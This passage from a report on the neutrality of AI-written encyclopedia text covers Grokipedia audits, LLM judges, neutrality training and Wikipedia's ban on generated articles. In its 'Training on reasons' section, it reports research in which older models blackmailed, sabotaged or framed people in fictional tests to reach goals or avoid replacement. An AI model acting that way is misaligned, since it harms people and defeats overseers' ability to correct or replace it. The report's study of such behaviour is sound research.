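A Republican at +0.5 moves 0.18 to the right, a Democrat at −0.3 barely moves, and a Democrat at −0.5 moves about 0.05 to the left. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia exaggerates differences between politicians instead of favoring one party, perhaps because the model writes about each politician as their supporters would. They found no extra slant toward Republicans whose races had received money from xAI founder Elon Musk's political action committee, though a small effect is possible.

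If the model wrote in the voice of each politician's supporters, both liberals and conservatives should get kind biographies. That seems to conflict with the harsher treatment that Vlahos and colleagues found for social liberals. Differences between the samples may explain part of the conflict. One study covers politicians in many countries and assigns each the ideology of their party, while the other covers Americans and uses individual votes. The classifier also can't distinguish taking a politician's side from describing what the politician supports, so it could label a critical account of many liberal votes as liberal. Neither study collected human ratings, which would be the obvious way to settle the matter.

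Framing needs to be measured separately from support. For example, both encyclopedias report that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed a law restricting abortion in 2019, but Grokipedia begins the sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". That description may be accurate and easy to source, so a support check would not flag it. Whether it belongs there is a question of neutrality, and it might be useful context in a paragraph about DeWine's record on abortion.

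### How Grokipedia's text is produced

Outsiders know the broad process, in which Grok drafts the articles, readers suggest changes through a form, and Grok accepts or rejects them. At launch, 56% of articles carried a notice that they adapted Wikipedia's text, and these stayed much closer to the original than the other articles did. Hadad and colleagues found that Grok was more likely to rewrite pages with many references or recent disputes between editors.

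The process has also changed several times. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, studied 225,496 suggested edits on 34,519 pages. They found signs of a mass rewrite on March 14, 2026. Many accepted edits were then relabeled as rejected in the public log, even though some of the changes were still in the text. They found no decisions on any suggestion from late April onward, and archived copies of about 480 pages showed no change to the articles. Grok was checking articles and processing suggestions again by the end of September, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026). IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026) reported version 0.3 on October 1.

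These changes make the older audits harder to apply to the current site. For the politicians Vlahos and colleagues studied, the average article shrank from about 15,500 words in version 0.1 to 6,500 in version 0.2. The political slant was more stable. Koch and Posztos measured almost the same shifts for the same politicians in February and November, before and after the apparent rewrite.

xAI has not disclosed the model's full instructions, how it finds and selects sources, or how much its staff intervene. The slant could therefore come from Grok's learned prior, from its instructions or from the pages it retrieves, and the audits can't separate these causes. Grokipedia also publishes no definition of neutrality comparable to NPOV. It shows what one company's system produced, but it is not a test of how well a model writes when someone gives it Wikipedia's policy and a good set of sources.

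### Can a language model judge neutrality?

Most of these results depend on an LLM judge or a smaller classifier. The best evidence that a model can do this job comes from Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*. They interviewed senior specialists in fields such as journalism, law and foreign policy, and turned their reasoning into written standards with examples that pass and fail. The judge first classifies the user's question and then applies the rules for that type, because a balanced answer to a factual question differs from a balanced answer to a "should" question or to a request to argue one side.

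Two other experts independently marked about 160 chatbot answers as neutral or not. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72. The formula is

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would give. About 100 of the answers failed the neutrality test, which implies that the experts disagreed on roughly 13%. The judge matched their final verdict on 86% of the answers, so it did about as well as a second expert. On whether a biased answer leaned left, right or neither way, the experts agreed less (0.65) and the judge was right 78% of the time.

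This is encouraging, and it partly fills the gap left by studies that treat one editor's decision as correct. But the judge graded chatbot answers about the news, not encyclopedia articles, and all the researchers are affiliated with Forum AI, which built the judge. They also tested Claude without the experts' standards, but only on source quality. When Claude had to devise its own scale, it was barely better than chance at identifying poor sources (0.03 on a similar agreement scale), while the version with the standards scored 0.79. The guided version had an advantage because the experts' own categories defined a poor source, but the difference is still very large.

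A high agreement rate can overstate how well a judge evaluates articles. In the *Wiki Live Challenge*, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people on 83.6% of 390 verdicts, compared with 80.7% for GPT-5 and 72.3% for the weakest judge tested. However, the agents lost to Wikipedia in about 71% of all comparisons. If the verdicts in the human sample were similarly uneven, a program that always picked Wikipedia would agree with people about 71% of the time without reading the articles. The sample also covered only ten pairs of articles, and there is no separate agreement figure for its 100 verdicts on neutrality.

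Judge models can also disagree with each other. The four in the study by Vlahos and colleagues gave identical ratings to only 24% of the articles, with an alpha of 0.40, so an editor who used only one would get a result that depended heavily on which model it was.

The judge may also share the writer's leanings, especially if both come from the same company. Suppose that an article leans by *a* and that the judge's idea of neutral is off-center by *j*. The judge then measures a − j, and if the two are equal, a biased article appears perfectly neutral. Comparing two articles removes the problem as long as *j* is the same for both, since

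(a₁ − j) − (a₂ − j) = a₁ − a₂

Grok rated 65.6% of Grokipedia's articles neutral and 70.0% of Wikipedia's, so it did not simply prefer its own work. But its gap of 4.4 percentage points was the smallest of the four models, while Claude's was 19.5. Grok may have been lenient toward its own style, or it may have been poor at distinguishing the two encyclopedias. DeepSeek also had a small gap, 5.5 points, though it had no connection with Grokipedia.

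The subtraction fails if a judge reacts differently to human and machine prose. For example, an LLM judge could share the crowdworkers' preference for GPT-4's rewrites over Wikipedia editors' rewrites. This is a particular risk when measuring a win rate against human articles.

### An audit of a drafting system

An editor who wants to know whether a system leans could test it on 100 contested questions, including the drinking age. One draft on one question is too little evidence. The audit would have these steps:

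1. Ask each question in both directions, with the same passages, and code both drafts by the position they favor, not by whether they agree with the question.
2. Run the test for brand bias, with swapped outlet names, on some of the drafts. Compare the space, order and verbs that each passage gets.
3. Check support and coverage separately, against the passages and the list of required claims.
4. Have three judges from different companies rate neutrality, preferably none of them from the company whose model wrote the drafts. Let them answer "neutral", and give them the editor's note on how much weight each view deserves.
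5. Have experienced editors rate a random sample of the drafts without seeing the judges' verdicts. The sample must include drafts that the judges considered neutral, or the editors can't find what the judges missed.

The reversed questions separate a lean from a habit of agreeing with the user. Suppose that a positive stance score means a lean toward change. If the drafts average +0.30 when the question proposes change and −0.14 when it proposes the status quo, then

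lean = (0.30 − 0.14) / 2 = +0.08

agreement with the question = (0.30 + 0.14) / 2 = 0.22

Most of the apparent slant in the first set of drafts came from the wording of the questions.

The remaining lean of +0.08 needs a margin of error. The two drafts on a question are related, so the editor should average them first and treat the audit as 100 results, not 200. If those averages have a standard deviation of 0.5, the 95% margin is

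1.96 × 0.5 / √100 = 0.098

The lean could be anywhere from about −0.02 to +0.18, so this audit hasn't shown that the system leans at all. Reducing the margin of error to 0.05 would take about 384 questions. Producing more drafts on the same 100 questions would help much less, because a system's lean may vary by subject.

That margin covers only the choice of questions and assumes that the judges are right. The human sample tests that assumption. Suppose the judges call 20% of the 200 drafts biased, and editors then rate a sample of 50 drafts. The editors find eight biased drafts that the judges missed and clear two that the judges had flagged. The net difference is six out of 50, or 12 percentage points, so a better estimate of the share of biased drafts is 32%.

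The correction itself has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the true share could plausibly be from 20% to 44%. Halving that margin would take about 200 editor ratings. Adding a fourth judge would help only if it made the panel agree more closely with the editors.

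## Training the policy into the model instead

If an audit finds that a drafting system leans toward one framing, an editor can change the model's input or the model itself. In the earlier illustration, where the log-odds of a framing were b + w × e, retrieval mainly changes e, the balance of the evidence. A written rule also shifts the log-odds, but only while it is in the input. Training changes the model's parameters, so it can alter both the prior lean b and the response to evidence w for every later draft.

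Training is worth considering when a model keeps making the same mistake even though it has the right rules and sources. The experiments described earlier found two candidates for training. Giving GPT-4 the neutrality principles did not make it significantly better at spotting biased sentences, and a warning did little to weaken models' preferences for named outlets. Training can't replace the sources, however, because facts from a model's memory come without citations.

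### Three hundred rated answers

In *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025) trained a Google model to give neutral answers to questions on disputed topics. They first built a dataset of 300 entries, each with a question, a human-written answer, a neutrality rating and links to sources. The entries cover 89 topics that are controversial in the United States, including the drinking age.

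Four writers in Brazil, France and the United States wrote the answers. They differed in religion, race, gender and sexual orientation, though not much in age or income. They read the opening of Wikipedia's NPOV policy, including its five principles, then researched a topic and wrote one or two paragraphs. Two of the other writers usually checked each draft for missing arguments and loaded words, and the author revised it until they approved. The team later began dropping answers that still fell short after two revisions. Topics close to a writer's own life took the most rounds of revision and caused the most distress. Some writers asked friends or relatives with opposing views to explain those views.

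The writers also produced biased answers on purpose, alternating between positions they held and positions they rejected. This was much faster, and they enjoyed it.

Fourteen people then rated the answers from 0 to 5. Two experts rated all 300. Ten crowdworkers read Wikipedia's definition, trained on half of the dataset and rated the other half. Each answer's score is the average of three to five ratings, and a score of at least 3 counts as neutral. By this standard, 172 answers were neutral, and 132 of them scored 4 or more. The four example answers that Hoffmann and colleagues print are all about the drinking age.

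| What the answer does | Score |
|---|---|
| Asks why people who can vote and enlist can't drink, and says the law makes no sense | 0 |
| Describes the movement for a lower age and the limits in other countries, but not the other side | 2 |
| Gives both sides in general terms | 4 |
| Explains the current law, then gives a more detailed argument for each side | 4.33 |

A Wikipedia editor would probably still send the best answer back. It doesn't mention road deaths, a main argument for the current age. It says that "a growing number of people" want change without naming a source, and it ends with that side's view. A model trained on this answer would learn its faults as well as its strengths.

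### Reinforcement learning with a small adapter

With only 300 examples, adjusting every parameter of a large model risks overfitting, where the model learns the examples too closely and does worse on anything new. Hoffmann and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Where the model would multiply by a matrix W, it multiplies by

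W + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With the rank of 4 that the researchers used, B has four columns and A has four rows, so together they contain 32,768 numbers, or 0.2% as many.

Starting from the model PaLM 2, the training had three stages:

1. **Learn to grade.** One adapter turned a copy of the model into a reward model, which scores answers for neutrality. It learned from all 300 rated answers, including the biased ones.
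2. **Learn to imitate.** A second adapter learned to reproduce the 132 best answers.
3. **Learn from the grades.** The model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and the training adjusted the second adapter to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is the reinforcement learning stage, and it ran for 2,000 steps.

The third stage needed no further human writing or rating. Skipping the second stage left the model far less neutral, with 83.8% of its answers passing the final test instead of 99.1%.

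For that test, the researchers put 119 topics (the original 89 and 30 new ones) into ten question templates, which gave 1,190 questions. Some templates were neutral and others pushed for one side, such as "Everyone should back up [topic], right?" In some runs the model also received a prompt with a one-sentence definition of neutrality. An LLM, Gemini 1.5, graded the answers. The table combines the results for old and new topics.

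| Model | Neutral | Has supporting details | Avoids oversimplifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no prompt | 40.5% | 56.0% | 65.8% |
| Untrained, with prompt | 80.3% | 35.3% | 42.1% |
| All three stages, no prompt | 93.7% | 69.7% | 87.6% |
| Imitation only, with prompt | 97.06% | 60.25% | 68.74% |
| All three stages, with prompt | 99.08% | 85.21% | 91.43% |

The prompt alone doubled the share of neutral answers but made them less detailed, perhaps because vague statements about two sides are an easy way to sound neutral. Training improved all three measures, and training combined with the prompt gave the best results.

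Hoffmann and colleagues mainly compare the last two rows, both trained models. Reinforcement learning cut the number of answers that failed the neutrality test from 35 to 11 out of 1,190. That gain of two percentage points is smaller than the judge's error rate, since the judge disagreed with the human labels on 5% of the 300 dataset answers. Its error rate on the test may well be higher, because nearly a third of the dataset answers scored 1 or less and were presumably easy to classify. The improvements in detail and nuance are much larger and more convincing.

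The models with adapters showed no significant difference between old and new topics. Models that had all their parameters retrained did worse on new topics. With the prompt, the fully retrained reinforcement learning model included supporting details in 84% of answers on old topics and 63% on new ones. The adapter results are good evidence that the adapters learned something more general than 89 sets of arguments. But the new topics were also American controversies, used the same ten templates and had answers of similar length, so the test provides little evidence about encyclopedia articles.

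The measure of supporting details also doesn't check whether they are true. In one answer, the trained model wrote that the US Supreme Court had ruled in 2019 that partisan gerrymandering "is not unconstitutional". The court actually ruled that federal courts can't decide such claims. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that the model, which had no retrieved passages, still invents facts, so more detail without sources gives an editor more to check.

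### A different definition of neutrality

The writers worked from Wikipedia's policy, but the project deliberately departed from it. It aimed to reduce polarization by helping people understand one another, so it did not rank scientific arguments above emotional or spiritual ones. A peer-reviewed study and a widely held moral view could appear on an equal footing. Hoffmann and colleagues say that this differs from the goal of an encyclopedia.

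They reduced this problem by excluding topics with a scientific consensus. But a single topic can include both empirical questions and questions of value. On the drinking age, a model trained to treat all arguments as equal might present the traffic research and the argument that the law is unfair as rebuttals to each other.

The study also leaves open how to find the viewpoints. Its writers chose them by hand from sources such as Wikipedia, ProCon, news articles and scientific papers. A drafting system would still need retrieval or an editor to find them.

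### Training a model to treat both sides alike

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that some bias shows up only when a reader compares answers. A model might criticize one party bluntly and the other with many caveats. Each answer could be defensible on its own, but together they would favor one side.

Their test uses 50 pairs of subjects with similar roles on the American left and right, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. The model has to praise and criticize both members of each pair, in five phrasings. An LLM judge then gives two scores:

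- **Sentiment consistency** is high if the two answers in a pair match in tone, framing and emphasis.
- **Helpfulness consistency** is high if the model does what the user asked, without refusing or hedging. Despite its name, it is an average over single answers and doesn't compare the two sides.

Training used a separate set of about 500 prompts for each score. The first set contained open requests such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi". Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two reference answers to each request, one with a hidden left-wing slant and the other with a hidden right-wing slant. A judge rated where the new model's answer fell between them on a scale from 1 to 5, and how helpful it was. The reward was the product of two numbers.

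| Answer | Balance | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and substantive | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted and substantive | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced but evasive | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted and substantive | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The second set contained questions about how good or bad a particular position or politician is, and the reward depended only on helpfulness. Phan and colleagues needed both sets because a model rewarded only for balance can score well by hedging everything, and one rewarded only for helpfulness can score well by giving a slanted argument for whatever the user wants.

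They trained an adapter for Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. Sentiment consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and helpfulness consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best of the larger commercial models they tested, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. Gemini was the judge in training, but GPT-5.5 graded these results. The trained model also had the highest average under three other judges. One of the five test phrasings matched the training prompts almost exactly. Helpfulness consistency rose by about 62 points on that phrasing and by 27 to 53 points on the other four. Sentiment consistency rose about as much on average on the other four as on the matching one.

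The training also changed things it did not target. When the model had to choose between policy proposals, its position moved from -8.1 to -5.0 on a left-to-right scale where Bernie Sanders was at -11.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5. This supports the idea that training changes the prior itself. An editor who trains away one fault should therefore test for side effects.

### Why consistency is not the same as NPOV

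Due weight depends on how many reliable sources support each view, which the midpoint between two slanted answers doesn't measure. Phan and colleagues warn that if the reference answers are lopsided, the model will learn a lopsided idea of balance. Even perfectly symmetrical reference answers would not show how much support each view has in reliable sources.

The helpfulness score is a worse fit. Phan and colleagues count "presenting both sides without resolution" as excessive caution that should score low, but Wikipedia asks for that when a dispute is unresolved. Hoffmann and colleagues' model often gave both sides even when a user asked for one, so it would presumably lose points for behavior that its training rewarded. Neither target is wrong, but the helpfulness score suits a chatbot that helps people argue, while presenting both sides suits a reference source.

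Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the instructions on even-handedness that Anthropic uses in its own chat application. Sentiment consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but helpfulness consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, so the average hardly changed. They conclude that prompting is no substitute for training. For an encyclopedia, though, sentiment consistency matters far more than helpfulness consistency, and the prompt raised it by more than 11 points.

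### What the AI companies measure

Anthropic released its own test of political bias in November 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the company wants Claude to treat competing viewpoints "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". The test pairs requests from opposing sides, such as arguing for and against a lower drinking age. A model passes if it helps with both, or declines both when a request is unacceptable.

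eWeek reported in its article *Anthropic* that, at the launch, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Phan and colleagues ran the public version on newer models in 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored 90%, and Grok 4.3 scored only 53%. Their training raised Qwen3-14B's score from 82% to 98%. The two sets of scores may not be comparable if the graders differed.

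The choice of grader matters. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 graded 250 of the prompts again. The largest disagreement was over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer looked helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, describes the model as slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's measure, as Phan and colleagues describe it, has a grader look for five techniques of bias in single answers instead of comparing pairs of answers. That is closer to an editor's job, since a reader sees one article without a counterpart written from the opposite side.

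A model can score high for even-handedness and still show a good deal of slant. GPT-5.5 scored 90% on Anthropic's even-handedness test but 38.0% for sentiment consistency, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 90% and 39.3%. A model can evidently help both sides while writing about them quite differently. None of these tests measures how well a model writes a neutral paragraph from a fixed set of sources, so an editor can't use the scores to choose a model for drafting.

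### Training on reasons

No one can write a training example for every case a policy covers, so the value of training on a policy depends on how well the model applies what it learns to new cases. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, though the problem they worked on was that some of the company's older models had blackmailed or sabotaged people in fictional tests to reach a goal or avoid replacement.

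Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaved well reduced the rate of bad behavior only from 22% to 15%. When the answers in the examples also discussed the values behind the decision, the rate fell to about 3%. Both sets of examples showed good behavior, so most of the improvement seems to have come from including the reasons for it.

A less similar dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, matched the best results from the scenario training with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The model also did better on a broader audit. To make the data, Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should act and why. Without the rewrite, the rate of bad behavior was 19% instead of about 1%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution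 and on stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

The equivalent for neutrality would be to train on explanations as well as finished paragraphs. An example might explain why "campaigners said" is better than "campaigners claimed", or why a moral objection shouldn't appear as a rebuttal to a traffic study. This is only a guess by analogy, because Kutasov and colleagues tested for misconduct such as blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes, not for neutral writing. Blackmail is also easier to recognize than a paragraph that gives one side slightly too much space.

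Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The post sets out research priorities and doesn't test neutrality either. But it came seven months after the more hopeful results, and it fits one of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained directly on blackmail-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but still misbehaved in very different situations more often than later models did.

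The most important difference for writing under a policy is between short answers from memory and drafts from retrieved sources. Neither Hoffmann and colleagues nor Phan and colleagues gave their trained models any documents. It is quite possible that a model trained to be neutral would still follow a one-sided set of passages, as the untrained models did in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

### Choosing between retrieval and training

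| | Retrieval with written rules | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Little to start, but every draft needs a longer input | Examples, ratings and computing at the start, then shorter inputs | The highest |
| Revising the policy | Edit the text, and the next draft can use it | Correct the examples and train again | Edit the text now, and retrain if old habits persist |
| Checking | Compare the draft with the rules and sources supplied | Test many outputs, because the parameters can't be read like a policy | Check each draft, and audit the model for leans |

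Hoffmann and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much work the examples take. A writer took one to two hours to research and draft three neutral answers. At that pace, 172 answers would take about 57 to 115 hours, before any peer review. The dataset also needed at least 900 ratings. That would be far too much work for one paragraph on the drinking age, but fairly little for an encyclopedia with thousands of articles to draft. Training also requires access to the model's parameters, or a company willing to do it, which rules it out for many users of closed models.

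A cheaper compromise is to train only the reward model that grades the answers. When PaLM 2 wrote ten answers to each question and the reward model picked the best, 86.9% of the chosen answers were neutral, compared with 80.3% when PaLM 2 wrote a single answer from the same prompt. PaLM 2 itself did not change, so this could also work with a closed model, though generating the answers would cost ten times as much.

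The strongest argument for keeping most of the policy in the input is that the policy may be revised. If an encyclopedia trained a model on Hoffmann and colleagues' examples and later decided that research findings should outrank moral arguments on factual questions, it would have to find and correct every answer that taught the old rule. Until then, the model's training would conflict with the written policy, and no one has measured which the model would follow.

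It therefore makes sense to start with retrieval, and to train only if the audit finds a lean that persists across many subjects. The training examples should teach habits that apply to every article, such as attributing opinions, choosing plain verbs and not linking facts that no source links. The weight of each view depends on the subject and changes with the literature, so it belongs in the editor's note, where the next editor can quickly correct it.

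## Which parts people still write and check

In most of the methods described so far, a model writes the paragraph and an editor supplies the rules, the sources and a note on weight. But on March 20, 2026, English Wikipedia's volunteer editors banned the use of language models to write articles, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. A model can still help someone prepare a drinking-age paragraph for Wikipedia, but a person has to write it.

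### The English Wikipedia guideline

Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models bans using them to generate or rewrite article content, on the grounds that generated text often violates several core content policies. The ban does not distinguish between text from a model's memory and text based on retrieved sources, so it applies even when the retrieved sources are reliable. Editors should generally follow the guideline, with occasional exceptions.

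It also has two standing exceptions. The first lets editors ask a model for suggestions on their own writing and accept some of them after review, as long as the model adds no content. The guideline warns that a model may go beyond the request and change the meaning, so that the cited sources no longer support the text. GPT-4's neutrality rewrites carried the same risk. The first version of the guideline allowed "refinements", but a week after the vote, Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quoted a version that allowed only "basic copyedits". That wording would not cover having a model neutralize someone else's paragraph, though changing "claimed" to "said" in one's own draft would presumably still qualify.

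The second exception covers translating articles from other language editions, under separate guidance. Engadget's *Wikipedia has banned AI-generated articles* notes that translators must also meet a fluency standard.

The previous guideline, which Willison (2025) quotes, dated from November 2025 and covered only new articles written from scratch. Ellia Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, proposed the stricter one, and editors backed it by 44 votes to 2. Lebleu co-founded WikiProject AI Cleanup, whose volunteers have looked for and repaired AI-generated text since 2023. According to Quartz, Lebleu said that reports about language models were overwhelming editors.

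AI agents were another reason. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) describes a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist that wrote several articles and edited other pages in early March. Lebleu pointed out that an agent can run all day and do far more damage than a person, even one using a model.

Some editors objected to the guideline. David Lovett, who writes a newsletter about Wikipedia, told Adair that it wasn't strict enough. An opponent quoted by The Slop, a little-known news site, argued that it gives people a reason to lie about using AI. That objection has some merit, because the ban is hard to enforce against someone who denies using a model. Some people write like language models, so the guideline requires more than stylistic evidence before editors impose sanctions. It advises editors to look at the person's recent edits and at whether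 the text complies with the content policies, so someone still has to check the text against its sources.

### Other divisions of work

The German-language Wikipedia adopted its own ban on AI-generated articles in February 2026. heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports that almost two thirds of participants voted for it, a much narrower margin than on English Wikipedia. Wiki Education, which teaches students and others to edit Wikipedia, is stricter than English Wikipedia's guideline. On Grokipedia, by contrast, the model writes and readers can only make suggestions.

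| | Who writes the article text | What else models may do |
|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | People | Suggest basic copyedits to an editor's own writing; translate, under conditions |
| German Wikipedia | People | Translate, look for errors, help with research |
| Wiki Education's programs | People | Help with research and give feedback on drafts; the organization discourages AI copyediting and translation |
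| Grokipedia | Grok | Accept or reject readers' suggestions |

The Nordic encyclopedia whose editors drew up a standard for its chatbot uses the chatbot to answer readers' questions from its articles. A mistake in an answer doesn't change the article.

One weakness of Grokipedia is that readers depend on Grok to process their corrections. Masnick and Moody, in *grokipedia*, a collection of Techdirt posts, quote DiResta and Robertson's account of trying to add that SpaceX had gone public in June 2026. The fact was well sourced and undisputed, but the suggestion stayed in review, along with similar ones from other readers. When Grok stopped processing suggestions, readers had no way to make the correction themselves.

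### What volunteers find

Wikipedia volunteers who clean up generated text find real references attached to the wrong claims, as well as invented references. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) reports an October 2026 interview with IEEE Spectrum in which Lebleu described models that found a real source and then misreported its contents. In one example from the cleanup project, a generated passage in an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* cited real German and French documents that were off topic, and the French one was about a different organism.

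Wiki Education, which brings in about 19% of English Wikipedia's new active editors, published the best figures in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (January 2026). It ran all 3,078 articles its participants had created since 2022 through Pangram, a commercial detector of generated text, which flagged 178 (about 6%). About half of the staff then spent a month checking the flagged articles against their sources.

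Only 7% of the flagged articles, or about 12, cited sources that didn't exist. But more than two thirds failed verification, meaning they cited a real, relevant-looking source for information it didn't contain. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed verification.

Wiki Education gives no failure rate for unflagged articles. Students also misread sources, so without that rate we can't tell how much of the problem came from the models. The models probably account for most of it, because beginners working by hand are unlikely to get nearly every citation in an article wrong.

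Neutrality has suffered too. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, found that the articles their detectors flagged were often self-promotional or favored one side of a controversy. Sage Ross, chief technology officer of Wiki Education, offers a reason in the organization's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026). Promoters once had to work to imitate Wikipedia's neutral tone, and editors could judge a stranger partly by the quality of the writing. Now anyone can produce that tone with a model, so editors can no longer infer much about the writer from it.

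### With and without retrieval

Much of this text probably came from chatbots that had received no sources, but these figures don't distinguish it from text written with retrieval. ChatGPT was by far the most popular tool in a later survey of Wiki Education's students, and it can answer with or without searching the web. The low rate of invented sources doesn't show that students used retrieval either. Search tools return real pages, but a model without one can also produce the titles of real books and papers from its training.

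The web-searching agents in the *Wiki Live Challenge* also cited many pages that didn't support their statements, so retrieval alone does not make citations reliable. Ross said in September 2026 that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but that connecting a particular claim to a particular source "is where AI usually completely breaks down."

Wiki Education's results are therefore weak evidence about a model that works from a fixed set of passages and a list of claims, each paired with the exact words that support it. Such a system should do better because each claim starts from a passage. People would have to do a similar sentence-by-sentence check to find out how much better.

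### The case for using models more

A ban on generated text still allows many other uses of AI tools. Wiki Education tried some of them with seven classes in fall 2025 and asked students to fill in an anonymous survey each time they used an AI tool. Students described the tool as helpful in 87% of the 102 responses. They used it to find gaps in articles, locate sources and correct grammar. Some gave it their own draft and a checklist of requirements and asked whether the draft met them. No one reported using it to write the text. The survey was informal, some students answered several times, and a tool can seem helpful without improving the article.

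Models can also look for citations that don't support the claims they're attached to. SIDE, a tool introduced in 2023, flags weak citations on Wikipedia and suggests replacements. The University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24* reports that when Wikipedia users compared SIDE's suggestions with the existing references, they were twice as likely to prefer neither as to prefer SIDE's suggestion. In those cases an editor would still have to find a source, but would know where one was needed. A cleanup volunteer has built a newer tool that compares claims with sources, but Lebleu says it makes mistakes too.

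There is a good argument for using models to flag doubtful statements in articles, even if they aren't accurate enough to write the text. An editor can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, but an error that stays in an article can mislead readers for years.

GPT-4 was much better at removing biased words from a sentence that an editor had already flagged than at deciding which sentences were biased, so an editor could mark a phrase, ask for three alternatives and choose one or none. English Wikipedia would allow this only for basic copyedits to the editor's own writing. An exception for replacing a single loaded word in existing text might be worth testing, since software could reject any suggestion that changed more.

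### The case against

The main problem with generated drafts is the time it takes to check them. People who write from sources do part of the checking as they read and write. With a generated draft, an editor may read a finished paragraph before opening the sources. If most of the citations are wrong, the editor has to do the research anyway and also dismantle the draft. Wiki Education concluded that its staff would spend far more time verifying generated articles than they would researching and writing the articles themselves.

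Someone else often has to do that work. A person can generate a Wikipedia article in a minute and leave volunteers to spend hours fixing it. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal social contract under which editors put real effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them.

Fluent text also makes errors harder to notice. Most of the edits Wiki Education reverted looked acceptable until someone opened the sources. The Slop quotes an editor, NicheSports, who said in the debate over the guideline that "almost no one reviews LLM-generated content sufficiently", although most people think they do. If so, a rule allowing generated text after human review would be weaker than it sounds.

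Editors can also lose control of what the text conveys. Editors who use models said in 2025 interviews that they had to heavily rework promotional output. A Wiki Education student asked a chatbot to make a draft more casual, then discarded the result because it no longer captured the student's point. A beginner may accept a change in meaning that an experienced editor might notice, because the new version reads better.

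Detectors can't remove the need for this work. Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* cites research in which heavy users of language models were right about 90% of the time when judging whether an article was generated, and it warns volunteers not to trust their impressions too much. As with checks for biased sentences, many flags would be false alarms. If one new article in ten were generated, someone with that accuracy on both kinds of article would flag as many human-written articles as generated ones. Even a high score from a detector is not enough for a speedy deletion on English Wikipedia.

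Wiki Education uses Pangram only to choose which text to check. *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), the organization's July update, explains that staff remove flagged text from live articles and ask the participant to quote the passage that supports each claim. If the participant can do this, the text can return, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The flagged share of student work has fallen to just above 10% since mid-2025, when Wiki Education began giving new guidance and sending automatic warnings. The organization can't tell how much generated text Pangram misses, so part of the drop could be due to students learning to avoid detection.

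Jimmy Wales, a co-founder of Wikipedia, told AFP in June 2026 that newer models make up less information but that the problem was still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). The case against generated text would weaken if models could reliably match claims to sources, but it would not disappear, because a well-cited paragraph can still leave out a point of view.

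### A review order for the drinking-age paragraph

The following order of checks suits a generated draft, if the publisher allows one, or a draft that a person wrote for Wikipedia. Before a reviewer reads the draft, whoever produced it should attach the exact quote that supports each claim, as Wiki Education asks its participants to do. Software can then confirm that each quote appears in the source passages, that every citation label is valid, and that the paragraph has at most 150 words. A model can list claims that seem to go beyond their quotes.

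The reviewer's own time should go first to what these checks can't settle:

1. **Missing views.** Read two or three overviews of the debate before opening the draft, and write down the significant views. Suppose that the overviews discuss letting 18-year-olds drink beer but not spirits, and none of the five passages mentions it. No comparison between the draft and its passages could reveal the gap. The reviewer has to find another source.
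2. **Weight.** Count the words that each view gets and compare them with the overviews. If the draft spends 60 words on secret drinking and 20 on road deaths, while the overviews treat road deaths as the central issue, the proportions need to change. Check also that "researchers disagree" does not describe a split of 18 studies to two.
3. **Wording.** Check each sentence against the list of rules, and see whether one side repeatedly gets the last word. A model can suggest alternatives for a phrase that the reviewer has marked.

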